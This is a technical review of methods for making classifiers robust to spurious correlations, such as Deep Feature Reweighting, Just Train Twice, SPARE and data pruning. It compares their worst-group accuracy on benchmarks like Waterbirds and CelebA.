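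A score with two features shows how a classifier can recognize the bird and still get the picture wrong. Let $b$ be $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird, let $g$ be $+1$ for water, $-1$ for land and 0 for grey, and let the last layer compute

$$f = 1 \cdot b + 2 \cdot g.$$

A waterbird on land scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and is misclassified as a landbird. On a grey background, the same bird scores $+1$ and is classified correctly. Refitting the two weights on data with four groups of equal size corrects the mistake. In such data, changing the background weight from 2 to $-2$ swaps the losses of the majority and minority groups, so both weights give the same average loss. Because the logistic loss is convex, a weight of 0 gives a lower average loss than either.

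Real networks come fairly close to this description. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the logit for a Waterbirds image was roughly the sum of the logits for the bird on grey and for the background without the bird. They also reversed the task, making the background the label and the bird the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy was then 77.4% on the original images and 93.1% on images without birds, so the problem isn't a special preference for backgrounds.

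### Deep Feature Reweighting

Their remedy, Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

1. Train the network with ERM on the whole training set. This step needs no group labels.
2. Take a held-out set with group labels and subsample it to groups of equal size. For Waterbirds, this leaves about 500 pictures.
3. Run the network on these examples and record the inputs to its final layer, which are 2,048 numbers per picture for a ResNet-50. Rescale each of them to mean 0 and variance 1.
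4. Replace the final layer with a logistic regression fitted to these numbers. An $\ell_1$ penalty, proportional to the sum of the absolute weights, sets many of the weights to exactly zero.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for ten random balanced subsets, and average the ten sets of weights.

The penalty strength is the only setting to tune in the second stage. The table compares the result with ERM and published results for group DRO. It gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

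| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9 (98.1) | 91.4 (93.5) | 92.9 (94.2) |
| CelebA | 46.9 (95.3) | 88.9 (92.9) | 88.3 (91.3) |
| MultiNLI | 65.9 (82.8) | 77.7 (81.4) | 74.7 (82.1) |
| CivilComments | 55.6 (92.1) | 69.9 (88.9) | 70.1 (87.2) |

DFR roughly matched group DRO on three datasets and fell three points short on MultiNLI. It needs group labels only for the validation set, not the whole training set, but it fits weights to the validation data, which group DRO uses only for tuning.

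The result also depended little on the quality of the original classifier. Across eight training configurations on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before refitting and from 88.0% to 93.1% afterwards. The $\ell_1$ penalty and the averaging both improved accuracy. Without the penalty, accuracy fell to 87.7% on Waterbirds, which has four times as many features as examples. On CelebA, a single logistic regression reached about 85%, and an average of three reached 88.6%.

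Retraining more of the network on the same small balanced set didn't help. Refitting the last two layers gave 93.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, while training every layer from scratch gave 35.6% and 77.8%. A few hundred pictures are far too few for a network to learn new features from, though they are enough to weight existing ones.

DFR also takes little compute. After computing the features, Kirichenko and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ImageNet network on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single GPU. Tuning group DRO, by contrast, requires training the whole network several times.

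The ImageNet experiments had more modest results. In one, the team refitted the last layer on pictures that combined objects with random backgrounds. Replacing the background of a test picture then left the prediction unchanged 92.4% of the time, compared with 87.5% before. Another experiment tried to reduce the tendency of ImageNet networks to classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, as in a picture of a cat with the skin of an elephant. The original network followed the shape in 21.4% of such pictures. Refitting on a version of ImageNet with its textures replaced by painting styles raised the rate to 34.0%, but accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell from 76.0% to 65.1%. Refitting on both stylized and ordinary pictures gave a shape rate of 30.6% and an ordinary accuracy of 74.5%. A network trained from scratch on the stylized pictures followed the shape 81.4% of the time, so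 refitting the last layer achieved only a small part of the gain possible with full training.

### New examples or better balance?

DFR can also take its balanced set from the training data, but this usually works less well. Worst-group accuracy with this version was 90.2% on Waterbirds, 80.7% on CelebA, 71.5% on MultiNLI and 58.0% on CivilComments.

Kirichenko and colleagues attribute this to the network having already fitted the minority examples in its training set, perhaps by memorizing them, so that their features no longer resemble those of new minority examples. A last layer refitted on the old examples therefore learns weights that don't suit the new ones. To test this, the team removed the minority groups from the first stage of training and used them only to refit the last layer. Accuracy rose to 89.0% on CelebA, 73.0% on MultiNLI and 66.5% on CivilComments, even though the network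 that produced the features had seen no minority examples.

On Waterbirds, the same change made no difference (89.9%), so the explanation doesn't account for the validation data's advantage there. The validation set may have a simpler advantage, which is that it contains more of the rare pictures. A balanced set of about 500 pictures has roughly 125 waterbirds on land, while the whole training set has 56.

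Later studies found that refitting could help even when the held-out set was as imbalanced as the training set, which suggested that new data alone might be enough. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte et al., 2025) tested this by varying the ratio of minority to majority examples separately in the two stages. For a fair comparison, the ERM networks also trained on the held-out examples. Refitting helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced. On CivilComments, refitting with a given ratio gave almost the same worst-group accuracy as ordinary training with that ratio.

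DFR therefore does no more to remove spurious correlations than balanced data does, but it needs only a small balanced set. Hill and colleagues found the same pattern on Waterbirds and CelebA with Swin-Tiny, a small vision transformer, so it isn't limited to convolutional networks like the ResNet.

They had started with a different explanation, but their results supported neither part of it. The first part was that during long training, the features of each class can shrink towards a single point, mostly determined by the majority group. The second was that the features of new examples would not have shrunk in this way, and gradient descent on them might find a max-margin classifier that ignores the spurious feature. In fact, the features had not collapsed even after three times the usual training, and the refitted layer was still some way from the max-margin solution after ten times the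 usual number of steps. A group's smallest margin in the held-out set also predicted its test accuracy poorly, with correlations between −0.14 and 0.53. These results are a reason to be cautious about applying the max-margin theory of Chaudhuri and colleagues to last layers trained for a normal length of time.

### Decoding the stacked images

The Waterbirds networks started from pretrained weights, so they may have been able to recognize birds before training on Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues ran a stricter test by training a small ResNet from random weights on the stacked images of Shah and colleagues. The upper half of each image showed a 0 or a 1. The lower half determined the label and showed one item from one of three pairs: a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. The upper digit agreed with the label in 95%, 99% or 100% of the training images.

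After training, they fitted a logistic regression to the network's features on balanced data and measured how well it recovered the lower half. When the correlation was 95% or 99%, worst-group accuracy for all three pairings almost matched that of a network trained on the lower half alone.

When the correlation was 100%, the original classifiers had a worst-group accuracy of zero, and how much refitting the last layer could recover depended on which images were paired. Some recovery would have been possible even without training on the lower images, because features learned for one kind of picture are often useful for another. To measure this, the team trained control networks on the upper digits alone, then refitted the last layer on the stacked images. The controls reached 92.5% for the 7s and 9s, 92.1% for clothing and 61.4% for vehicles.

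The network trained on both halves clearly beat the control only with the 7s and 9s, where it reached 99% accuracy. With clothing, refitting gave high accuracy for both the network and the control, so the result is no evidence that the network had learned anything about clothing. With vehicles, the network again did no better than the control, and its accuracy of 61.4% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Shah and colleagues' conclusion that the network ignores the photograph therefore holds in its original setting, where the digit always indicates the correct label, but not when 1% of the images are exceptions.

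A test on colored digits gave a result in between. It used five classes, no flipped labels and a small network trained from random weights. When color always matched the label, refitting the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from zero to 77.3%, compared with 94.5% for a network trained without the correlation. When color matched 95% of the time, refitting raised worst-group accuracy from 40.8% to 91.6%.

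### Where the core features come from

If ordinary training already yields good features, it is unclear what group DRO adds. Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) used DFR to investigate this in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*. They trained networks with ERM, reweighting and group DRO, then refitted each network's last layer on the same balanced data and compared the results, so that any remaining difference had to come from the features.

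Refitting the last layer raised ERM's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 68.8% to 91.1%, while group DRO's went from 90.6% to 90.0%. Across six datasets, including Waterbirds, satellite images and chest X-rays, the robust methods beat ERM by at most one or two points once every network had a refitted last layer. The best group DRO networks hardly improved with refitting, except on the satellite images, where the held-out pictures also came from later years than the training pictures. Group DRO thus seems to succeed mainly by finding good weights for the last layer.

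Izmailov and colleagues found that weight decay and early stopping, which group DRO had depended on, mostly affected the last layer. On CelebA, training without weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was refitted and the highest afterwards.

The choice of network and its pretraining mattered more. Izmailov and colleagues trained 78 networks on each of Waterbirds and CelebA, and 40 on each of the satellite and X-ray datasets. On every dataset except the X-rays, networks with higher average accuracy on ordinary data also had higher worst-group accuracy after refitting. ConvNeXt Large, a convolutional network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached a worst-group accuracy of 97.2% on Waterbirds and 92.2% on CelebA. Vision transformers had no clear advantage over convolutional networks of similar average accuracy.

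For a ResNet-50, Kirichenko and colleagues had distinguished how much of this comes from training on the biased dataset and how much was there already. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent after refitting the last layer.

| Starting weights | Trained on the biased dataset? | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | no | 88.7 | 73.1 |
| Random | yes | 53.9 | 85.0 |
| ImageNet | yes | 92.9 | 88.3 |

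On Waterbirds, most of the useful features come from pretraining. A pretrained network that never trained on the dataset gets within about four points of the best result. A network trained only on the dataset's 4,795 images does little better than guessing. Training ConvNeXt Large on Waterbirds raised its accuracy only from 94.0% to 94.3%. Because the larger ImageNet has classes for many of the same bird species, Izmailov and colleagues advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of whether a method learns good features.

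The grey-background experiment therefore shows that training on biased pictures largely preserves an existing ability to recognize birds, which is a weaker claim than that such training teaches this ability. CelebA better supports the stronger claim, because a network trained from random weights on the biased data learned enough about hair color to reach 85.0% with a retrained last layer, compared with only 39.8% with its original last layer.

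### Features that mix the two cues

A new last layer can lower the weight of a feature, but it cannot split a feature that responds to both the core and the spurious cue. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, looked for such features in a network that classifies skin lesions as benign or malignant. Nearly half of the benign pictures in the dataset show a colored patch on the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. To fill the missing group, the researchers pasted patches into malignant validation and test pictures. Accuracy in percent was:

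| Group | ERM | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3 | 77.7 |
| Benign, patch | 100.0 | 95.8 |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4 | 85.8 |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0 | 98.6 |

Le and colleagues report that refitting raised accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% in the group that had the lowest accuracy under ERM. A different group had the lowest accuracy after refitting, so worst-group accuracy as usually defined rose only to 77.7%.

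They then mapped the image regions that activate individual features. Some features responded only to the lesion and some only to the patch. Others responded to the lesion unless the image also had a patch, in which case they responded to the patch. DFR kept some of these features. The maps cover only a few examples, and the researchers warn that such maps may be inaccurate.

Under ERM, pasting a patch onto malignant lesions did not change accuracy on them, although it should have lowered accuracy if the network treated patches as a sign of a benign lesion. The low accuracy on malignant lesions may be due more to their rarity than to patches, since benign pictures outnumber malignant ones more than seven to one in training. After refitting, the network classified patched lesions of both classes more accurately than unpatched ones. Pasted patches may look different from real ones. If so, the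 "balanced" data contained a new spurious feature, because only malignant pictures had pasted patches.

Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured the mixing more directly, using images that each stack a digit and a photograph. They replaced either the photograph or the digit with one from another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The core share is the change from replacing the photograph, divided by the sum of the two changes. It was 95.6% for a network trained without a spurious correlation, 69.9% for ERM and 81.6% for DFR. Refitting therefore removed less than half of the excess reliance on the digit.

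Chew and Wang trace the problem to a step just before the last layer. A convolutional network computes each feature at many positions in the image, and most common designs then average over the positions. At a single position, a feature usually responded to either the digit or the photograph, but the last layer receives only the average, which combines the two. They therefore replace the plain average with a weighted one whose weights depend on the image, and train this step together with the last layer on the balanced data. This raised the core share to 95.2%. The share was only 85.7% when they kept the plain average and retrained the last convolutional layer along with the last layer.

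Stacked images are ideal for this method because the two cues never overlap. Position also separates a bird from its background well, but it should help less where both cues occupy the same region, as with the shape and texture of one object. Even so, Chew and Wang report that their method consistently beat DFR on six benchmark datasets.

A network may also discard useful information before the last layer. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, therefore used balanced data to select features from all layers and fitted the new classifier to those. This gave higher worst-group accuracy than DFR on CelebA (88.6% vs. 86.0%) and on HAM10000, a dataset of skin lesions (69.7% vs. 67.3%), but lower accuracy on Waterbirds (90.9% vs. 92.8%). The gain on HAM10000 is about the size of the variation between runs, and the CelebA result is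 about the same as the 88.3% that Kirichenko and colleagues reported for the last layer alone. Most of the selected features came from the later layers. On these datasets, earlier layers therefore seem to add little useful information to the last one.

### Fine-tuning choices and newer networks

DFR's advantage also depends on how well the ERM network was trained. LaBonte and colleagues studied class balancing, which equalizes the number of examples per label and needs no group labels. On CelebA and CivilComments, drawing examples of the rarer class more often helped early in training, but worst-group accuracy later collapsed to about the level of training without balancing. They think the network overfitted the few minority examples in the rarer class because it trained on them repeatedly. Discarding examples of the larger class avoided the collapse on CelebA and gave a worst-group accuracy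 of 74.1%. On Waterbirds this did harm, because it discarded most of the 184 landbirds on water.

The collapse seems to affect mainly the last layer. Hill and colleagues took CelebA networks harmed by poor class balancing and refitted their last layers on class-balanced data, which brought worst-group accuracy back to about the level of the best-balanced ERM network. Balancing the groups improved it further, so group labels are still useful even with class balancing.

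Larger pretrained networks generally had better worst-group accuracy when the classes were balanced with a suitable method. This was true even among networks that fitted every training example, where the gain was up to 12 points. Larger networks had done worse in the 2020 experiments of Sagawa and colleagues. LaBonte and colleagues also found that, even after class balancing, the features of minority examples almost always varied more along their main direction than those of majority examples in the same class. The classes where this difference was largest usually had the largest gap in accuracy. More varied features are harder to classify with a single linear boundary, which could limit how much retraining the last layer helps.

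Recent tests confirm that DFR depends on the features it receives. Octadion and colleagues applied it to a ResNet-50 they had trained with a simple setup and reached 81.2% on Waterbirds and 85.1% on CelebA, compared with the published 92.9% and 88.3%. They used a different set of test images, so the training setup may not explain the whole difference.

The scale of the features also matters. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* combines whitening with DFR, which raised the average of the group accuracies on Waterbirds. Whitening also helped an ordinary last layer on DINO ViT-B/16, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, although on CelebA rescaling each feature worked about as well. On MultiNLI, worst-group accuracy was much higher with features from the language model DeBERTa-v3-base than with features from the older BERT, which agrees with the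 finding that pretraining matters more than the robust training method. All of these networks are much smaller than the language models of 2026.

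## Finding minority examples without group labels

Even Deep Feature Reweighting needs group labels for a few hundred examples. Other methods instead use the way a network learns each example to estimate whether it belongs to the minority.

### Training twice

Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, proposed one of the simplest methods of this kind:

1. Train a network with ERM for a short time.
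2. Collect the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second network on all the data, repeating each of the collected examples many times per pass.

The method assumes that the first network's errors are mostly minority examples, which the XOR theorem gives some reason to expect.

Suppose that the first network misclassifies 200 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images, and that 150 of these errors are among the 240 minority images. If each error gets a weight of 50, the minority's share of the total training weight rises from 5% to

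$$\frac{150 \times 50 + 90}{200 \times 50 + 4{,}595} = \frac{7{,}590}{14{,}595} = 52\%.$$

The result depends heavily on which images the errors are:

| Minority images among the 200 errors | Minority's share of the weight | Share of the weight on misclassified majority images |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 52% | 17% |
| 100 | 35% | 34% |
| 30 | 12% | 58% |
| 10 | 5% | 65% |

With 10 minority images, the errors are no better than a random sample, and the minority doesn't benefit. If the misclassified majority images are blurred or unusual, the second network mostly learns to fit them. If they are mislabeled, as some Waterbirds images are, it mostly learns the wrong labels.

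In the actual experiment, fewer than half of the errors were minority images. Liu and colleagues report how overrepresented each group was among the errors, which gives these approximate shares:

| Group | Share of the training set | Share of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 19% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 27% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 53% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 1% |

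More than half of the errors were waterbirds on water, where the background agrees with the label. The researchers think this is because waterbirds are rare in the training set. Upweighting these errors is still useful. With the researchers' chosen weight of 100, waterbirds make up about 68% of the weight on water backgrounds and 56% on land backgrounds, compared with 85% and 2% in the original data, so the background becomes a poor predictor of the label. If the waterbirds on water were not upweighted, waterbirds would make up only about 13% of the weight on water backgrounds, and a water background would predict a landbird. When the researchers removed these images from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%.

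Replacing every collected image with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy only to 86.0%, so the number of errors from each group matters more than which images they are.

The next table compares the method with ERM and group DRO. It gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | ERM | Just Train Twice | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 72.6 (97.3) | 86.7 (93.3) | 91.4 (93.5) |
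| CelebA | 47.2 (95.6) | 81.1 (88.0) | 88.9 (92.9) |
| MultiNLI | 67.9 (82.4) | 72.6 (78.6) | 77.7 (81.4) |
| CivilComments | 57.4 (92.6) | 69.3 (91.1) | 69.9 (88.9) |

On average, Just Train Twice closed 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO without any group labels for the training data. (It did use group labels in the validation data to choose the stopping time and the weight, as several of the methods below also do.)

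Some of this gain comes from balancing the labels rather than from finding minority examples. On CivilComments, toxic comments about each demographic group were about 8.5 times as common among the first network's errors as in the training set. Since 11% of all comments are toxic, this means that nearly all the errors were toxic comments, so the method mostly balanced the labels. Liu and colleagues note that label balancing alone does about as well as group DRO on this dataset. On CelebA, about three quarters of the errors were blond women, who belong to a majority group but have the rarer label. On MultiNLI, where the labels are already balanced, the method closed only about half of the gap. The first network misclassified nearly 30% of that training set, and the worst group was only 2.2 times as common among the errors as in the data.

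On Waterbirds, the method worked well when the first network trained for 40 to 60 passes over the data and less well outside this range. A network that trains long enough to fit every training example leaves no errors to collect. Updating the error set during the second stage can also lower worst-group accuracy, which was 88.6% with updates every 50 passes but 77.1% with updates every 10. Presumably the second network soon classifies the upweighted minority images correctly, so they drop out of the set.

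### Clustering the outputs

Just Train Twice misses a minority image if the network classifies it correctly, which can happen even when the network relies on the background. SPARE, introduced in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2024), therefore uses the network's outputs instead of its errors to find minority examples.

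They analyze a wide two-layer network trained with the squared loss. Each input is the sum of a core feature, a spurious feature and noise, with all the features at right angles to each other. At the start of training, the network behaves almost like a linear model. Leaving out the noise, its output in the direction of the correct label $y$ grows in proportion to

$$\|v_{\text{core}}\|^2\, \frac{n_y}{n} + \|v_{\text{sp}}\|^2\, \frac{n_{y,\text{sp}} - n_{-y,\text{sp}}}{n}.$$

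Here $n_y$ is the number of examples with label $y$. The second term compares how often the example's spurious feature occurs with its own label and with the other label, so it is positive for majority examples and negative for minority examples.

If both features have a strength of 1, the Waterbirds group sizes give 1.49 for landbirds on land, 0.59 for landbirds on water, 0.41 for waterbirds on water and −0.49 for waterbirds on land. Only the last group is misclassified, but landbirds on water have much lower outputs than other landbirds. SPARE can find both minority groups because it clusters the outputs separately for each label. It does this in the first one or two passes for pretrained networks, then draws examples from small clusters more often as it trains.

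The theorem requires the majority groups to be much larger than the minority groups and the spurious feature to be strong enough to stand out from the noise. Otherwise the clusters overlap. A related theorem covers a slightly later stage of training and requires the spurious feature to be less noisy, relative to its strength, than the core feature.

SPARE reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.6% on Waterbirds and 90.3% on CelebA. In the same comparison, Just Train Twice reached 83.1% and 81.5%, and ERM reached 62.6% and 47.7%. On Waterbirds, combining SPARE's groups with the upweighting step of Just Train Twice gave 86.2%, so SPARE's sampling rule accounts for more of its advantage over Just Train Twice than its clustering does.

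The difference was larger on UrbanCars, where the type of car correlates with both the background and an object next to the car. Just Train Twice reached 55.8% and SPARE 76.9%. Reducing reliance on one cue can increase reliance on the other. When the first network of Just Train Twice trained for one pass, a misleading background lowered the final network's accuracy by 8.1 points and a misleading object lowered it by 13.3. With two passes, the drops were 23.3 and 5.3 points.

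Yang and colleagues also tried SPARE on a part of ImageNet with no known spurious correlations. The clusters showed that the network treated green leaves as a sign of an insect, which made it mistake frogs on leaves for insects. SPARE raised accuracy on the minority frog pictures from 80.8% to 92.3%. All the reported accuracies for this group are multiples of 1/26, so it may contain as few as 26 test pictures, in which case SPARE led the network to classify three more of them correctly.

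### Disagreement between two networks

Both methods are based on the assumption that the network relies most on the spurious feature early in training. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) found that this is wrong for CivilComments, where worst-group accuracy fell as training continued. Their method, selective last-layer fine-tuning, finds examples on which a fully trained network and an earlier version of it disagree.

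Suppose that the logit is a weighted sum of a core and a spurious feature, each $+1$ or $-1$. The early network gives both features a weight of 1, and the finished network raises the core feature's weight to 3 and leaves the other at 1. For a majority example, where the two features agree, the probability of the correct label rises from 0.88 to 0.98. For a minority example, where they conflict, it rises from 0.50 to 0.88. The two networks therefore disagree far more about the minority example, and this would still be true if their weights were swapped, which would make the early network the better one. LaBonte and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a linear last layer with core, spurious and irrelevant features.

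The method ranks held-out examples by disagreement, obtains labels for the top few, and fine-tunes the last layer on them with balanced classes. It needs as few as 20 labels, and always fewer than 3% of the held-out labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over three runs. The three middle rows show methods that fine-tune the last layer on a small selected set.

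| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class-balanced ERM | 81.9 ± 3.4 | 67.2 ± 5.6 | 61.4 ± 0.7 | 69.2 ± 1.6 |
| Random examples | 91.1 ± 1.9 | 80.2 ± 6.4 | 80.5 ± 1.6 | 65.0 ± 4.0 |
| Largest errors | 92.6 ± 0.8 | 83.0 ± 6.1 | 62.7 ± 4.6 | 72.2 ± 2.2 |
| Largest disagreement | 93.0 ± 0.3 | 83.9 ± 0.9 | 79.1 ± 2.1 | 70.7 ± 2.5 |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 92.4 ± 0.9 | 87.0 ± 1.1 | 81.8 ± 1.6 | 70.8 ± 0.8 |

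Selecting examples by disagreement nearly matched Deep Feature Reweighting on most of the datasets, but so did selecting them at random on Waterbirds and CivilComments. In the held-out Waterbirds data, each kind of bird already appears equally often on both backgrounds, so a selection rule has little room to improve on random choice. Disagreement had a clearer advantage over random selection on MultiNLI and gave more consistent results on CelebA.

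Selecting examples by error failed on CivilComments. LaBonte and colleagues suggest that the misclassified examples are too hard to learn without changing the earlier layers. But on MultiNLI, selecting by error worked well even though the fine-tuned networks' accuracy on such examples was as low as 0%, so difficulty alone can't explain the failure.

Disagreement between two networks can also fail to identify minority images. If both networks confidently rely on the background, they make the same mistakes on these images and barely disagree about them. Ambiguous majority images could then rank above them.

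### Removing the examples that create the correlation

The methods so far try to find minority examples and give them more influence. In *Severing Spurious Correlations with Data Pruning*, Mulchandani and Kim (2025) instead remove some of the examples that have the spurious feature. They argue that a network learns the correlation mainly from a few of these examples, those whose core feature is hard to recognize.

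To test this, they trained a small ResNet on CIFAR-10 and measured each picture's difficulty by the network's error on it early in training. They then drew a line through 100 pictures of one class, 0.2% of the training set, and trained a new network. At test time, they added the line to pictures of another class. When the 100 training pictures were the hardest of their class, the network assigned almost all of these test pictures to the class trained with the line, at least with the more visible lines. When they were the easiest, the network used the line early in training but later stopped, and it assigned almost none of the test pictures to that class.

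This fits the theory of geometric skew, in which the half-hidden animals are what makes the background useful.

Mulchandani and Kim found the same pattern in a network trained to classify gender on a version of CelebA. In the training set, 10% of the men and none of the women wore glasses. Removing the hardest tenth of the men with glasses made the network much more accurate on women with glasses, but removing the easiest 97% didn't help.

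In practice, nobody may know which pictures show glasses. When the cue is weak, the pictures that contain it are spread evenly over all levels of difficulty. Removing a small share of the hardest pictures in every class is then enough, since these include the harmful ones. This pruning improved accuracy in the glasses task without group labels or hyperparameter tuning. Methods that infer groups from how easily the network learns each example could not separate the pictures in this task, even when half of the men wore glasses.

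Removing the hardest training examples fails when the spurious cue is strong. A water background then makes even a half-hidden waterbird easy to classify, so the hardest pictures are mostly minority examples, and removing them would make the problem worse. For Waterbirds and MultiNLI, Mulchandani and Kim therefore used group labels to find the hardest examples within the majority groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.8% to 90.9% on Waterbirds and from 65.9% to 75.9% on MultiNLI, but these results are not evidence that the method works without group labels.

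It is better to upweight the hardest examples when the spurious cue is strong and to delete them when it is weak. Without group labels, it may be hard to tell which case applies.

### Measuring the two features separately

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, explain why one difficulty score cannot serve both purposes. They study an extremely wide network that processes the core and spurious features in separate parts. Let $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$ be the strengths of the two features, and let $\alpha$ be the majority's share of the data. The average margin starts at zero and initially changes at the rate

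$$\frac{\beta_c}{2} \pm \frac{\beta_s(2\alpha - 1)}{2},$$

with a plus sign for majority examples and a minus sign for minority examples. If $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1) > \beta_c$, the minority's margin becomes negative. With $\beta_c = 1$, $\beta_s = 2$ and $\alpha = 0.95$, for example, the rates are 1.4 and −0.4.

Every majority example then has a lower expected loss early in training than every minority example. Common difficulty scores, including the one Mulchandani and Kim used, rise with the loss, so they mostly measure whether the background matches the label rather than how hard the bird is to recognize.

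Memorization-guided debiasing computes two scores instead. It first trains a network with extra weight on the examples it already fits well, which strengthens the network's reliance on the spurious feature. It then trains a second network, adding the logarithm of the first network's predicted probabilities to the second's logits. If the first network already gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, the second has little to learn from that example, so it learns mainly from examples whose labels the spurious feature does not predict. Each network's average loss over training is the score for its feature.

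The method first selects examples with a high spurious score, which are probably minority examples. It fills the remaining places with majority examples. These come from all levels of core difficulty or, when the method keeps more of the data, only from the easier ones. An ordinary class-balanced network then trains on the selected examples.

The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for networks trained on 10% of the data, except in the first row. The color of the colored digits matches the label 99.5% of the time. MetaShift contains photographs in different contexts, and UrbanCars-B is a version of UrbanCars.

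| Training examples | Waterbirds | Colored digits | MetaShift | UrbanCars-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.2 | 56.6 | 73.2 | 66.0 |
| Random 10% | 62.2 | 1.8 | 66.0 | 51.1 |
| 10% with the largest early error | 88.1 | 52.7 | 35.2 | 28.5 |
| 10% balanced using group labels | 92.7 | 71.7 | 70.1 | 84.0 |
| 10% selected with the two scores | 91.9 | 83.4 | 79.4 | 84.3 |

The third row supports the theory for Waterbirds. Keeping the images with the largest errors worked fairly well there, as expected if most of them are minority images. Keeping those with the smallest errors gave only 39.9%. On MetaShift and UrbanCars-B, however, keeping the images with the largest errors worked worse than keeping random examples. The two-score method did well on all four datasets, though average accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 98.0% to 92.8%.

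To check whether the second score measures what it should, Fazla and Hashemi also compared it with scores from a network trained on birds without backgrounds. For the 100 Waterbirds images ranked hardest by the second score, the two sets of scores had a cosine similarity of 0.918. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because losses are never negative and two lists of positive numbers often have a high cosine similarity.

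The method depends on the first network learning the spurious feature faster. With $\alpha = 0.6$ and the same strengths as before, $\beta_s(2\alpha - 1)$ is 0.4, less than $\beta_c$. Favoring easy examples could then strengthen the core feature in the first network, and the two scores would no longer measure separate things.

### Splitting the data by prototype margin

An inferred split can also supply the environments that invariant risk minimization needs. *ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) computes a prototype for each class by averaging the normalized features of its examples. An example's prototype margin is its similarity to its own class's prototype minus its similarity to the other class's prototype. After a short period of ordinary training, the method splits the data at the median margin. It then continues training with the IRMv1 penalty and a second penalty on the difference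 in loss between the two halves. Finally, it refits the last layer for several saved versions of the network, using validation data with group labels, and keeps the best one.

The theory assumes that the features of each example are the sum of a core part, a spurious part orthogonal to it, and noise. The spurious part raises the margin of majority examples and lowers that of minority examples. If the noise is small enough, every minority example has a lower margin than every majority example. Margins fail to separate the two groups if the network has not learned the spurious feature before the split, or if hard majority examples have equally low margins.

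Splitting the training set at the median margin can at most double the minority's share, so the low-margin half of Waterbirds could be at most 10% minority images. Wang and colleagues report 68% for the low-margin part and 1% for the high-margin part, but these figures apparently describe test images, where the minority's share is much larger.

ProME reached a worst-group accuracy of 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments. These are 0.2, 1.0 and 8.6 points above the published results for Deep Feature Reweighting. The researchers' own tests suggest that the split contributes little to these results. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, in percent, when they changed one part of the method at a time.

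| Version | Before refitting the last layer | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Split by prototype margin | 78.9 | 90.3 |
| Split by loss | 81.2 | 91.6 |
| Split by margin in a separate, fixed network | 69.0 | 90.6 |
| Split by prototype margin, but no penalties | 73.0 | 90.7 |

Before the last layer was refitted, the versions differed by up to 12 points. Afterwards they differed by 1.3 points, about the variation between runs, and the version without penalties did as well as the full method. On CivilComments, the differences shrank from 10 points to 0.3. The inferred environments made the original last layer more robust, but they did not improve a last layer refitted with group labels.

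## Testing the remedies when group labels and validation data are imperfect

Most methods that infer the minority examples still use true group labels in the validation data to choose hyperparameters and stopping time. In the workshop paper *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, Nguyen, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) examined this dependence. They interpreted existing algorithms as remedies for geometric and statistical skew, then compared them on different image classification datasets. They report that some methods need group labels, but the labels in standard benchmarks don't capture all the spurious correlations in the data. They also report that other methods train without group labels but make assumptions about their validation data that are unrealistic in practice. How well these methods work can also depend on which shifts the validation data represent.

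### Matching remedies to skews

In slides for a talk on this paper and the earlier theory, Nagarajan and colleagues recommend combining two remedies because neither addresses both skews. Upsampling the minority group is meant for the statistical skew, and logit adjustment, a form of the balanced max-margin method, is meant for the geometric skew. They also note that upsampling overfits, that logit adjustment helps only partially in high dimensions, and that the training dynamics of group DRO still need study.

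Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Avoiding spurious correlations via logit correction*, tried to address both skews with a single loss. Let $P(y,a)$ be the share of training examples with label $y$ and spurious feature value $a$. The loss adds $\ln P(y,a)$ to the logit of each label. For two labels $y$ and $y'$, the loss of an example with margin $m$ becomes

$$\log\left(1 + e^{-m + \Delta}\right), \qquad \Delta = \ln\frac{P(y',a)}{P(y,a)}.$$

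In Waterbirds, $\Delta$ is $\ln(3{,}498/56) = 4.1$ for a waterbird on land and $-4.1$ for a landbird on land. The waterbird therefore needs a margin about 8.3 higher than the landbird's to have the same loss. Its large initial loss counteracts the statistical skew, and the larger margin it needs counteracts the geometric skew.

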